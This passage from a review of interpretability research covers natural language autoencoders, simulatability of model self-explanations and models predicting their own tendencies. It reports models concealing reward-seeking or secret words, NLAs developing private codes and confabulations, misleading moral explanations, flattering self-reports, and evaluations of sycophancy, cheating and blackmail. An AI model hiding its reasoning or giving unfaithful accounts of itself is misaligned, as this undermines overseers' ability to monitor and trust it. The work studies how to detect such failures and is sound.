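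They also tested a description by editing it. Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "had to grab it", and it normally ended the second line with "rabbit". The description of its activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", passed both versions through the reconstructor, and took the difference between the two results:

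Δ = R(edited description) − R(original description)

They then steered the model by adding a multiple of Δ to its own activation at that point. With a large enough multiple, "rabbit" disappeared and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house". The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

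In a more direct test, similar to the plug-in evaluation, the researchers replaced the original activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description instead of adding a difference. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently made the older Claude Haiku 3.5 produce "mouse", using an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the plan for the rhyme. A replacement may therefore fail because the tester chose the wrong layer rather than because the description is wrong.

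Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge confabulation, meaning fluent claims that the evidence doesn't support. In the couplet case, some descriptions quoted lines of verse that weren't in the prompt. False claims are usually related to the subject. For example, a description of a text about Korean history named a real chronicle that the text never mentions. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?*, Zhang and Turner (2026) put the accuracy of the Opus 4.6 NLA at 64% for claims about themes, 28% for named things and 24% for details.

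Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), presents it as turning "Claude's thoughts into text", but advises reading the descriptions for their themes rather than for single claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give more weight to a claim if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens, because recurring claims were true more often. They could check this only for claims about the text, so it is unknown whether it also holds for claims about what the model is thinking.

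### Identifying a state without explaining it

A description can be good enough to rebuild an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue this in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, using an invented description with two clauses. The first clause lists words that activate the state, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second interprets the state as a decision by the model to break bad news gently.

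The list of words tells the reconstructor which activation to produce, so the first clause is enough to identify the state. The second makes a causal claim, which may add nothing the reconstructor needs. Šekrst and Geld compare three versions:

| First clause | Second clause | What the second clause tells a reader |
| --- | --- | --- |
| active on "sorry" and "unfortunately" | the model is deciding to soften bad news | the state's purpose, if true |
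| active on "sorry" and "unfortunately" | none | nothing |
| active on "sorry" and "unfortunately" | the model is estimating the reader's social class | a false purpose |

If the second clause has no effect on the reconstruction, all three versions get the same score. Otherwise, the score depends on whether the clause moves the rebuilt activation towards the original, which a false clause can do as well as a true one. An intervention could tell the versions apart. If the first version is right, suppressing the state should make the model deliver bad news more bluntly, which neither of the other versions predicts.

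The round trip shows that a description is sufficient to recover a state, but not that the description is causally accurate. The reproduction test had the same limit when applied to the story about hurried users.

Šekrst and Geld apply the argument to the use of NLAs that matters most to Anthropic, detecting whether a model suspects it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues can't observe that suspicion directly, so they varied things that should affect it. The descriptions mentioned testing more often on safety tests than on ordinary use, more often when the researchers steered the model towards thoughts of being tested, and generally less often when they made the test prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld accept that some state responds to these changes. But a state that represents only how artificial a prompt looks would respond the same way, so the results don't establish that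 the model believes it is being tested.

Sometimes identification alone is enough for a tester. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used NLAs to describe how the activations of models trained to conceal a secret word differed from those of the original models. For most of the models, the descriptions revealed the word. The researchers knew each secret word, so they could check the descriptions without knowing what role the word played in the model's processing.

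### The reply from steering

The couplet experiment seems to answer the objection. If the word "rabbit" had played no part in producing the rhyme, replacing it with "mouse" should not have changed the rhyme. But pushing the model towards "mouse" might make that word more likely in any context, whether or not the model had planned a rhyme.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' second experiment avoids this weakness. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but included a line of code in its instructions that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions did. The researchers then edited the descriptions to say that even numbers led to a penalty, and steered the model with the resulting difference in the rebuilt state. It gave odd numbers more often than it did after steering in a random direction. The edit contained no number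 for the model to repeat, so they conclude that the description had captured a belief that influenced the choice. However, the model's preference for even numbers depends on small details of the prompt, and the experiment seems not to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

Šekrst and Geld accept that such edits change behaviour. They argue that the edited word selects a different region of activation space and the reconstructor produces an activation there, which shows only that the word refers to a state. The steering addressed whether that state has the role the word suggests, but the reconstruction score did not, because a wrong word that led to the same region would have scored just as well.

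They also offer a weaker reading of the reward experiment. The added difference may act like a new instruction that even numbers bring a penalty. The model would respond to that instruction regardless of what the original activation represented.

These experiments show that a reconstructor can also be used to turn an edited sentence into an intervention with little effort, though they shouldn't be counted as evidence in favour of the score. Šekrst and Geld propose using reconstructors this way as a routine check on causal clauses. The tester edits the clause and measures whether the rebuilt activation changes. If it doesn't, the score doesn't support the clause, and the tester marks it as unverified. If it does, the tester steers the model with the difference between the two rebuilt activations and compares the result with what the clause predicts.

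The second step is open to their own objection, since successful steering may again work like an instruction. A tester can reduce this risk by also checking whether the state is necessary, which means weakening it without replacing it. If the model relied on a plan to end with "rabbit", weakening that plan should make "rabbit" less common even when the steering doesn't suggest another animal.

Šekrst and Geld also want NLAs to report identifying and causal clauses in separate fields. They would treat the error rate on checkable claims as the minimum error rate for claims about the model's processing, because nothing guarantees that the verbalizer is more reliable on claims that nobody can check.

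### Flipping one claim at a time

The argument about free-riding clauses rests on an idealised example. In practice the reconstructor reads every word, and any word might matter a little. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measured how much individual claims matter in a released NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model. Another model changed one specific claim in a description to a false alternative and left the rest alone. Dingeto then compared the reconstruction before and after:

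Δr(c) = r(z) − r(z with claim c flipped)

where r is 0 for a reconstruction no closer to the right activation than to an unrelated one, and 1 for a perfect reconstruction. The original descriptions scored 0.84. Of 1,517 specific claims, only 2.1% lowered the score by more than 0.05 when flipped. With a threshold of 0.02 the share was 4.2%, and with 0.10 it was 1.6%.

These figures are lower bounds, because the test misses some claims that matter. In a control, the method detected a topic known to be in the activations only 28% of the time. If flips missed specific claims at the same rate, the true share at the middle threshold would be about 7.5%, which is still small. The results also depend heavily on the quality of the edits. One model that Dingeto tried as an editor often rewrote the surrounding text too, which made the share of claims that seemed to matter roughly seven times too high.

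Most of the score comes from the general meaning of the description:

| Change to the description | Reconstruction score |
| --- | --- |
| none | 0.84 |
| paraphrase | 0.75 |
| grammatical words masked | 0.72 |
| synonyms substituted | 0.70 |
| words shuffled | 0.32 |
| content words masked | 0.04 |

Paraphrasing a description keeps its meaning and most of its score, while masking its content words removes nearly all of the score. Dingeto attributes the weak effect of specific claims on the score mainly to the activation itself. Simple decoders trained on single activations were about a third as good at recovering specific facts as at recovering the general topic. If the activation doesn't contain a name or a date, the verbalizer can invent one without affecting the score.

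Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, reached a similar result by using a released NLA's own reconstructor to test which of two descriptions better fit an activation. The correct description fit better in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of activations from other conversations, but in only 60.2% of comparisons with fluent descriptions that differed from it in a single false claim. The standard error for the latter figure was 6.7 points, so it is hard to distinguish from chance.

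The second test used only 35 descriptions, and Denamganaï took the verbalizer's own text as the true version, although it may already have contained false claims. The test also covers only claims that can be confirmed or refuted from the conversation. Even so, the gap between the two results is what we would expect from Šekrst and Geld's argument, since identifying an activation among unrelated ones is much easier than getting each claim about it right.

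### An NLA trained on false descriptions

Zhang and Turner gave an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B a warm start on falsehoods. To produce these, they told Claude to work out what a model would be thinking about and then write something related but untrue. For comparison, they trained a second NLA for the same model in the usual way.

| | Usual warm start | False warm start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
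| FVE after full training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| plausible claims after full training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

A claim counted as plausible if it was true of the text, with part marks for partly true claims. The two NLAs ended up with almost equal FVEs, although one made about eleven times as many plausible claims as the other. A tester could not tell from the FVE alone which of them had learned from lies.

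One explanation is that the reconstructor gets most of its information from a small true part of each description. Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when the rest of the description was false. When Zhang and Turner trained an NLA with only the paragraph about the end of the text, it reached an FVE of 0.67. Their other hypothesis is that the false claims vary regularly with the text, so the reconstructor can learn to work backwards from them.

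The training did remove content that was useless for reconstruction. Zhang and Turner had added a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage to every warm-start summary, and it vanished from the descriptions within the first 12% of the reinforcement learning. Descriptions have limited length, so the verbalizer gets a higher reward by replacing an irrelevant sentence with something that helps to identify the activation, even if the replacement is false.

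### More useful and less accurate

The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. If reconstruction rewarded truth, that rate should have fallen as the FVE rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had some reason to expect a fall, since deleting a true claim from a description hurt the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one. In the same experiment, deleting a false claim related to the text did more harm than deleting an unrelated one. Šekrst and Geld take this as a sign that the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the subject, and that true claims help more mainly because they are closest.

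Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that explanations got worse with training. They trained NLAs for three open models and had a judge model compare each claim with the source text. They combined the share of unsupported or contradicted claims and the number of writing faults into one index. This index rose with the FVE, with correlations of 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus. Two quantities that both increase over a training run can easily correlate this strongly, so these results don't show that one causes the other.

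Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of confabulation stayed flat, while Lek and colleagues found that it rose, perhaps because the studies used different models, texts and judges. Neither found that it fell, as it should if training rewarded truth. Much of the confabulation also predates the main training. In Zhang and Turner's ordinary NLA, only about a fifth of the claims were plausible immediately after the warm start.

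In the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, between 76% and 93% of the claims in the descriptions were unsupported or contradicted. Yet a reader model that saw only the description could choose the real continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. One source text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description had "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". All three names are wrong, but a reader still learns that the text is about to reveal somebody's real name.

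A reader may need to know little more than the topic to pick the right one of ten continuations. Lek and colleagues therefore also used pairs of similar texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". They measured how much better a reader could answer a question with the right description than with the description of the other text. This advantage roughly doubled early in training, so the descriptions conveyed more than the topic. But a reader might still be able to get everything in them from the source text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a model with the full text would do well on their own tests of this kind.

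The figures for unsupported claims also need care, because the judge compared the descriptions with the text and not with the activation. When Opus 4.6 has read only the first line of the couplet, nothing in that line supports a description that mentions a plan to end on "rabbit". A judge could count the plan as confabulation, although claims like this are what make an NLA useful. Most unsupported claims are probably not like this, since many are invented quotations and names.

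### Information that earns no reward

Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to a blind spot in the loss. The reconstructor has to commit to one guess, so its best possible error depends only on the average of the activations that fit the description. If μ is that average, the smallest expected error is

2 − 2‖μ‖

They illustrate this with four equally likely activations that point right, left, up and down. Suppose the real activation points right. The description "horizontal" is true and rules out half of the possibilities. The table gives the squared error if the reconstructor outputs the activation that points right.

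| Activation | Error | Still possible after "horizontal"? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| right | 0 | yes |
| left | 4 | yes |
| up | 2 | no |
| down | 2 | no |

Without the description, the expected error is (0 + 4 + 2 + 2) / 4 = 2. With it, the expected error is (0 + 4) / 2 = 2. Every other guess also gives 2 in both cases, because right and left average to zero, as do all four directions together. The verbalizer therefore gets no reward for a true and informative statement.

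Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a blurred copy of the activation along with the description, and the reconstructor has to remove the blur. Suppose the blurred copy lies halfway between "right" and "up". The word "horizontal" now rules out "up", so the reconstructor can choose "right", and the verbalizer gets credit for the word.

| Model | Type of NLA | Correct continuation chosen | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
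| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | released | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| | retrained with the usual loss | 97.6% | 83.7% |
| | Flow-NLA | 96.6% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | released | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| | retrained with the usual loss | 96.2% | 77.8% |
| | Flow-NLA | 96.2% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | retrained with the usual loss | 96.0% | 81.3% |
| | Flow-NLA | 95.4% | 72.8% |

Flow-NLA reduced the share of unsupported claims by 8 to 17 points compared with the usual loss, while staying almost as useful, but more than 60% of claims were still unsupported in every case. The blind spot explains why a true statement can go unrewarded, but not why a false one would be rewarded. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that their new reward can still favour unsupported wording. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) instead trains the verbalizer on preferences between descriptions.

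### Private codes and a second reconstructor

In the released NLA, most false claims made no difference to the reconstruction. Dingeto also found false claims that the reconstruction did depend on, in an artificial setting where the truth was known exactly. Small models learned from template stories, each with a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. The activation came from a point after the name, place and object but before the activity and ending, so it couldn't contain either of those last two.

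In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass, and she later juggles and finds a bead. In the NLA's description, she is at the market with a mirror, and she later paints and finds a shell. The description scored 0.94.

| Word in the description | True word | Fall in score when flipped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| market | forest | 0.10 |
| mirror | compass | 0.11 |
| paint | juggle | 0.14 |
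| shell | bead | 0.00 |

The three words that mattered most were all false. "Paint" mattered most, although the activation held no information about what Mia would do next. The verbalizer and reconstructor had evidently come to use these words as signals for something else. Dingeto calls this a private code, and it appeared in all five runs of standard training. It resembles the selectors that signalled a digit through a pixel's position, but this code looks like an ordinary sentence. It differs from a machine-only synonym such as "lack", which worked on a model that had played no part in the training.

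To detect a code, Dingeto gave the same descriptions to an independent reconstructor that had never seen the audited pair's output. The share of coded claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims that had affected the first reconstruction still affected the second. This comparison makes the check informative, because with a reconstructor that was simply worse, the true claims would have lost their effect too.

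Nobody has found such codes in a released NLA. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, translated them into French and shuffled their bullet points, with only small losses. Denamganaï had an uninvolved model rewrite descriptions, and the loss was just 2.1% of the distance to a description of a different activation. But these tests check for codes in the phrasing. A paraphrase of the story about Mia would presumably keep her at a market with a mirror, so a code carried by those details could survive. Swapping in an independent reconstructor is the stronger check because it can also expose a code made of false content.

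For a real model, it is difficult to choose which descriptions to train the second reconstructor on. Reusing the summaries from the audited pair's warm start would be convenient, but both reconstructors would then share any convention in them. In Zhang and Turner's experiment, a second reconstructor trained on the same false summaries might learn to decode the falsehoods just as the first one did. A tester would do better to use summaries from a different writer, checked against the text.

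Dingeto also tried to fix the problem through training. Rewarding the verbalizer for claims that affected the reconstruction raised the reward, but the claim-by-claim flips showed no improvement. Training the model under study to keep chosen facts easy to read from its activations did work. New NLAs for the artificial stories then stated those facts correctly, and the codes disappeared. On a small pretrained model, the share of stated words that were true rose from 6% to 44%. This remedy doesn't help an auditor who has to examine a finished model, because it changes the activations that the descriptions are about.

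## Predicting new behaviour from the description

A reconstructor can rebuild an activation from a description that gets details wrong, just as the story about hurried users was enough to shorten a copy's answers. A false description is less likely to pass if an observer has to use it to predict what the original model will do with new inputs. Simulatability is how much a description helps with such predictions.

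Suppose a user with the whole afternoon free asks the customer-service model a short question. An observer who believes the story about hurried users will predict a long answer, but the model gives a short one.

### Scoring the predictions

The test has five steps:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer and its explanation.
2. Choose related questions.
3. Show a predictor, usually another language model, the original question and answer, and have it predict the model's answers to the related questions.
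4. Repeat the predictions with the explanation added.
5. Put the related questions to the model and count the correct predictions in each round.

If A₀ is the predictor's accuracy without the explanation and A₁ its accuracy with it, then

simulatability gain = A₁ − A₀

normalised gain = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* takes the first formula from earlier work. It adds the second because a predictor that is already right 90% of the time can improve by only 10 percentage points. A normalised gain of 1 means the explanation made every prediction correct, 0 means it didn't help, and a negative value means it made the predictor less accurate.

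Suppose again that four in five questions to the customer-service model are short and one user in ten is hurried. A predictor that has seen one short answer and no explanation always predicts another short answer. The table compares this mix of questions with one in which the four combinations of question length and whether the user is hurried are equally common.

| Explanation | Correct, first mix | Normalised gain | Correct, equal mix | Normalised gain |
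| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 82% | | 75% | |
| "because the question was short" | 98% | 0.89 | 75% | 0 |
| "because the user was hurried" | 28% | −3.00 | 75% | 0 |

The test clearly separates the true explanation from the false one on the first mix, but it can't on the equal mix because each explanation gives the wrong prediction for one of the four combinations. The choice of related questions therefore matters as much here as it did for the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency.

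Questions that are too distant from the original cause a different problem. In an example that *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* borrows from earlier work, a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. An observer can't use this explanation to predict whether the model will say that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, because it doesn't mention how much the model believes a dollar bill weighs.

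### Reasons for single decisions

The same study applied the test to 18 models from five families. Six of its datasets consist of short records about people, with yes-or-no questions such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee will soon leave. The seventh contains moral dilemmas in which a car can continue straight or swerve. For the six sets of records, the related questions used other real records that differed from the original in at most two fields. Each dataset had 1,000 pairs of questions, and five models served as predictors.

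The explanations of all 18 models improved the predictors' accuracy, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points, a normalised gain of 11.0% to 36.5%. The last column below gives the share of cases in which all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation.

| Model | Without explanation | With explanation | Normalised gain | All predictors wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
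| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5 nano | 69.5% | 79.5% | 32.8% | 8.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.0% | 79.5% | 26.8% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

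Size helps small models, but the effect seems to level off. The normalised gain rose with every step in size among the six Qwen models. However, a Gemma model with only four billion parameters scored highest overall, and the commercial models showed no clear trend. More reasoning before the answer raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score slightly and made no difference to GPT-5.2's.

These gains also depend on the predictor. With Qwen3-32B, explanations raised accuracy from 65.0% to 76.9%, a normalised gain of 34%. With Gemini 3 Flash, they raised it from 79.4% to 84.2%, a normalised gain of 23%. Part of the improvement came from reducing a bias towards predicting change. When a model gave the same answer to the related question as to the original, predictors wrongly forecast a change in 17% to 39% of cases without an explanation and in 12% to 20% with one.

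Randomness in the models' own answers explains only part of the remaining errors. A predictor that always chose Qwen 3 32B's most likely answer would reach a normalised gain of 77.8%, more than twice the actual figure.

### Misleading explanations

The study calls an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors get the related question wrong after reading it. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 could let a car continue and kill four men or make it swerve and kill four women. It let the car continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it made the car swerve, which contradicted that principle and again killed four men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly in this dilemma.

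The label is harsher than the measurement justifies, because the measurement doesn't require the predictors to have been right before they read the explanation. They would probably have got some of the 6% to 15% of questions wrong anyway. A better measure would count only correct predictions that the explanation turned into wrong ones.

Averages across datasets also hide large differences. Explanations achieved 42.8% of the possible improvement in predictions on the diabetes questions but only 6.0% on the moral dilemmas, where several models' explanations made predictions worse. Gemma 3 12B's normalised gain on the dilemmas was −30.4%.

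### Predictors that ignore the explanation

A language model asked to predict another model's diagnosis can simply diagnose the patient itself. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) tested how much predictors do this in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, using small text classifiers as the models to predict. They chose test items so that the classifier got half of them wrong, which means a predictor that always gave the true label would score 50%. Given only the task description and class names, predictors scored above 70% on several datasets, so they must have shared at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. Adding explanations changed few of their predictions.

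Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_1" stops predictors from solving the task directly, but it also lets explanations score well just by revealing the names. Poché and colleagues tested a dummy explanation that only named the true class behind each label. It revealed nothing about how the classifier worked, yet it beat every real method they compared it with.

Instructing the predictor doesn't reliably solve the problem. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) uses the normalised gain with a prompt that tells the predictor to predict the other model's behaviour, not answer the question itself. When Poché and colleagues told their predictors to simulate the classifier, accuracy generally fell. They recommend oversampling the model's errors, where its behaviour differs from the correct answer, and including a dummy explanation that leaks the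 labels.

### Explanations borrowed from other models

A sensible explanation might help a predictor no matter which model wrote it. To test this, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer to the same question. The table shows the normalised gains, averaged over the top three models in each family, with each figure rounded separately.

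| Family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation | Difference (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

A model's own explanation helped predictors more than another model's did in every family, and all five differences are statistically significant. But the other model's explanation produced 88% to 95% of the same gain. Since predictors without an explanation were wrong on fewer than 30 questions in 100, the advantage of a model's own explanation is roughly one extra correct prediction per 100.

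The study attributes the difference to privileged self-knowledge, but its own example suggests a simpler reading. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2 stressed her short time at the company, while Sonnet stressed her low pay, junior position, age and education. When a related record gave the employee more education and a longer time at the company, the two models gave different answers. All five predictors were right about GPT-5.2 when they read its own explanation and wrong when they read Sonnet's.

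However, Sonnet was explaining its own decision, not GPT-5.2's, and its decision may well have rested on pay and position. The swap shows that explanations contain something specific to the model that wrote them, which is good evidence that they aren't interchangeable, but it doesn't show that an outsider lacked the information. A fairer comparison would be with an observer who reads fifty of GPT-5.2's past decisions and then explains the fifty-first. That observer might notice the weight GPT-5.2 gives to time at the company as easily as the operator could have plotted answer length against question length.

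### Descriptions of general behaviour

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models about tendencies rather than single decisions. Their nine evaluations covered tendencies such as demographic bias, cheating on a graded exam, lying under pressure and blackmail. They tested six small or mid-sized models, and three frontier models both with and without reasoning, for a total of twelve entries.

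Each evaluation has several conditions, and the researchers measured how often a model showed the behaviour in each. In the sycophancy test, for instance, a model answers exam questions in various subjects, and a user then insists that a different option is correct. Each subject, such as chemistry, is a condition, and the rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer. The model then predicts its own rate for each subject. The score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates, so a model does well if it predicts higher rates for the subjects where it gives in more often, even if its predictions are too high or too low overall.

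| Information given | Asked about itself | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 (same model, asked about AI agents in general) |
| its own measured rates in other conditions | 0.19 | 0.28 (Claude Sonnet 4, given the same rates) |
| the exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 (same model, asked about AI agents in general) |
| the exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.35 (average of what other models predicted for themselves) |

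More information improved the predictions, but asking the model specifically about itself did not. When the model could see the exact questions, asking about "capable AI agents in general" worked as well as asking about "you", and the small difference was within the margin of error. The average measured behaviour of the other models, which can be calculated without asking the model anything, was a better predictor than any of these methods, with a correlation of 0.53.

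The 0.35 exaggerates how well other models' answers fit, because averaging several sets of predictions removes noise that a single set contains. In the fairer one-to-one comparison, a model's predictions correlated at 0.27 with its own behaviour and at 0.25 with the behaviour of other models.

Such a result would be uninteresting if the models all behaved alike. They nearly did on the knowledge exam, where Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to a model. But they differed on a test of whether an airline's AI agent breaks company policy, where the share was about 97%. Even there, the models' predictions of their own violations correlated with the measured rates at only 0.11.

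Self-predictions based on the exact questions had a partial correlation of 0.12 with the model's own behaviour, after adjusting for the average behaviour of the other models. This weak signal could come from reading the questions well as easily as from self-knowledge. Frontier models were not detectably better than small ones at reporting on themselves, although the interval, from −0.12 to 0.17, is compatible with a modest improvement.

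### "Would you" and "would an AI"

The one clear effect of first-person wording was to make the answers more flattering. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description predicted a rate for themselves 15 percentage points lower than for a generic AI agent. When they were given the exact questions, the difference was 9 points. On the knowledge test, where a high rate is desirable, asking models about themselves raised the prediction. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the test results, so it deserves a little less weight than the claims they fixed in advance.

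Models tend to answer "would you" with a policy, such as "I would not", and a predicted rate of exactly zero, but the same models estimate a frequency when asked about agents in general. In an experiment that varied only the wording, 72% of answers about the self were exactly zero, compared with 49% of answers about a generic agent. Explaining the measurement in more detail could make the denial stronger. One Gemini model put its average rate of exam cheating at 75% when the description was vague and at 0% when the description specified that cheating meant picking a wrong answer for points.

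A tester who hears "I would not" therefore learns little about what this particular model does. Asking about AI agents in general gets answers that are about as accurate and less flattering. The rankings of the conditions also differ somewhat between the two wordings, so neither set of answers is just a corrected version of the other.

### Training on behavioural records

Models might learn about themselves from data on their own behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on each model's measured tendency to agree with statements, then tested them on categories of statement left out of the training. Self-prediction improved in all four. For Qwen2.5-72B, the correlation between predicted and actual behaviour rose from 0.76 to 0.85.

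But the training also changed how the models behaved. The tuned Qwen's predictions correlated more strongly with its behaviour before training (0.95) than after (0.85), so they partly described its old behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar say the same of Llama-3.3-70B, whose behaviour changed the most, but in their figures its predictions correlated more strongly with the new behaviour (0.93) than the old (0.74). The Llama result is closer to what Guo and colleagues found when they trained a model to predict the effect of removing part of its input. In either case, a tester has to measure the behaviour again after training.

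Training can also make a model's behaviour more typical, which makes it easier for anyone to predict. On the evaluation of demographic bias, Llama's self-reports improved by 0.22 after training, but predictions of its behaviour based on other models' behaviour improved by 0.13. Only the remaining 0.09 might reflect something the model had learned about itself.

The improvement hardly spread to other kinds of question. Another version of the training taught models to predict a property of their reply to a single prompt, such as its second word. Llama's accuracy on this task rose from 46% to 74%, but the average correlation for its reports on general behaviour rose only from 0.18 to 0.19.

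### Whether the two studies conflict

One study concludes that self-explanations help predict a model's behaviour and draw on self-knowledge, while the other concludes that models mostly describe AI assistants in general. Much of the apparent disagreement comes from the studies asking models for different things. An explanation of a diagnosis is about a record in the prompt, and the related record differs from it in one or two fields. A predicted rate of sycophancy is about many conversations, and a model given only a description can't see any of them.

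Blandfort and Pawar offer a hypothesis for why the second task may be harder. Whatever determines the reply to a single prompt must be present in the activations that produce that reply, so training can teach a model to report it. But the rate of a behaviour across many situations depends on all the model's weights together and may not appear in any one set of activations. Neither study examined a model's internals to check this.

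The studies also agree more than their conclusions suggest. Both found that most of the predictive value is generic. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, another model's explanation kept about nine-tenths of the gain, and in *Strangers to Themselves*, a question about AI agents in general did as well as a question about the model. Their results are closest where their subjects are most alike. The gain in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* was lowest on moral dilemmas, where a model's own explanation beat another model's by only 0.9 points, and most of the evaluations in *Strangers to Themselves* also concern morally loaded conduct. Generic descriptions would also help explain the null result of the quine test, since a receiver that already behaves like a typical assistant gains little from a description of one.

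The remaining dispute is small. The advantage of 1.7 to 4.3 points for a model's own explanations is statistically solid, while the advantage of 0.02 for general self-predictions is too small to be strong evidence. Adding the missing control to the first study could settle whether the task explains this difference. Each model would be asked how a typical AI would justify the same diagnosis, and the predictors would be given that text.

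### Comparing a model with an informed outsider

A correct self-prediction is evidence of self-access only if an outsider with the same information would do worse. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tried to give an outsider that information. They asked models to predict features of their own replies to given prompts, such as the second character, without writing the replies first. They fine-tuned Llama 70B on such facts about itself, and GPT-4o on the same number of facts about Llama.

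On new sets of questions, Llama predicted its own replies correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted Llama's replies correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted its own replies better than Llama did, at 49.4% against 36.6%. With more data, GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama still levelled off at about 35%. Binder and colleagues then trained GPT-4o further to change its behaviour, without including any questions about itself. Its self-predictions afterwards matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%.

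A model may predict the second character of its reply by working out the reply internally and then reading off that character. This would explain why self-prediction failed for longer texts. When models predicted the sentiment of a film review they would write, they did no better than guessing the most common answer. Llama also had no advantage in predicting its own sycophancy. It predicted whether it would give in with 74.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour with 76.5% accuracy. Without the comparison with GPT-4o, Llama's 74.5% against a baseline of 50% would have looked like self-knowledge.

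The outsider also has to resemble the model. In their study of grammar, Song and colleagues object that GPT-4o and Llama differ in many ways besides access to Llama's internals, and that these differences might make Llama harder for GPT-4o to learn. When they compared nearly identical models, they found no advantage for the model itself. They tested only open models without special training, so they can't rule out that training creates the ability. Their objection also applies to *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, which took the borrowed explanations only from other model families and so left out the most similar models.

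A very simple outside predictor can sometimes match a model's reports about itself. Singh and colleagues re-examined an experiment in which models learned to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' own activations. A small classifier that saw only the embeddings of the input words did as well as the models or better. In the paper on privileged self-access, Song and colleagues had models judge whether their own text was generated at a high or low temperature, the setting that controls how random the word choice is. The models did no better than chance, and no better than other models judging the same text.

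*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) is more favourable, reporting that frontier models have privileged access to their own policies, though performance doesn't carry over easily between models or tasks. A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), calls the evidence mixed. That seems right, because the best evidence for such access comes from short replies to single prompts, often after training, and doesn't extend to general descriptions of character.

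### Good predictions from a false cause

An explanation can predict a model's behaviour better than any outsider can and still be wrong about the cause. Suppose a model judges income from education alone but attributes its answers to occupation. A tester picks 100 related records, and each change in education reverses the model's answer.

| What differs from the original record | Records | Model's answer | Prediction from "occupation" |
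| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| neither | 60 | same | same |
| education and occupation | 30 | changes | changes |
| education only | 5 | changes | same |
| occupation only | 5 | same | changes |

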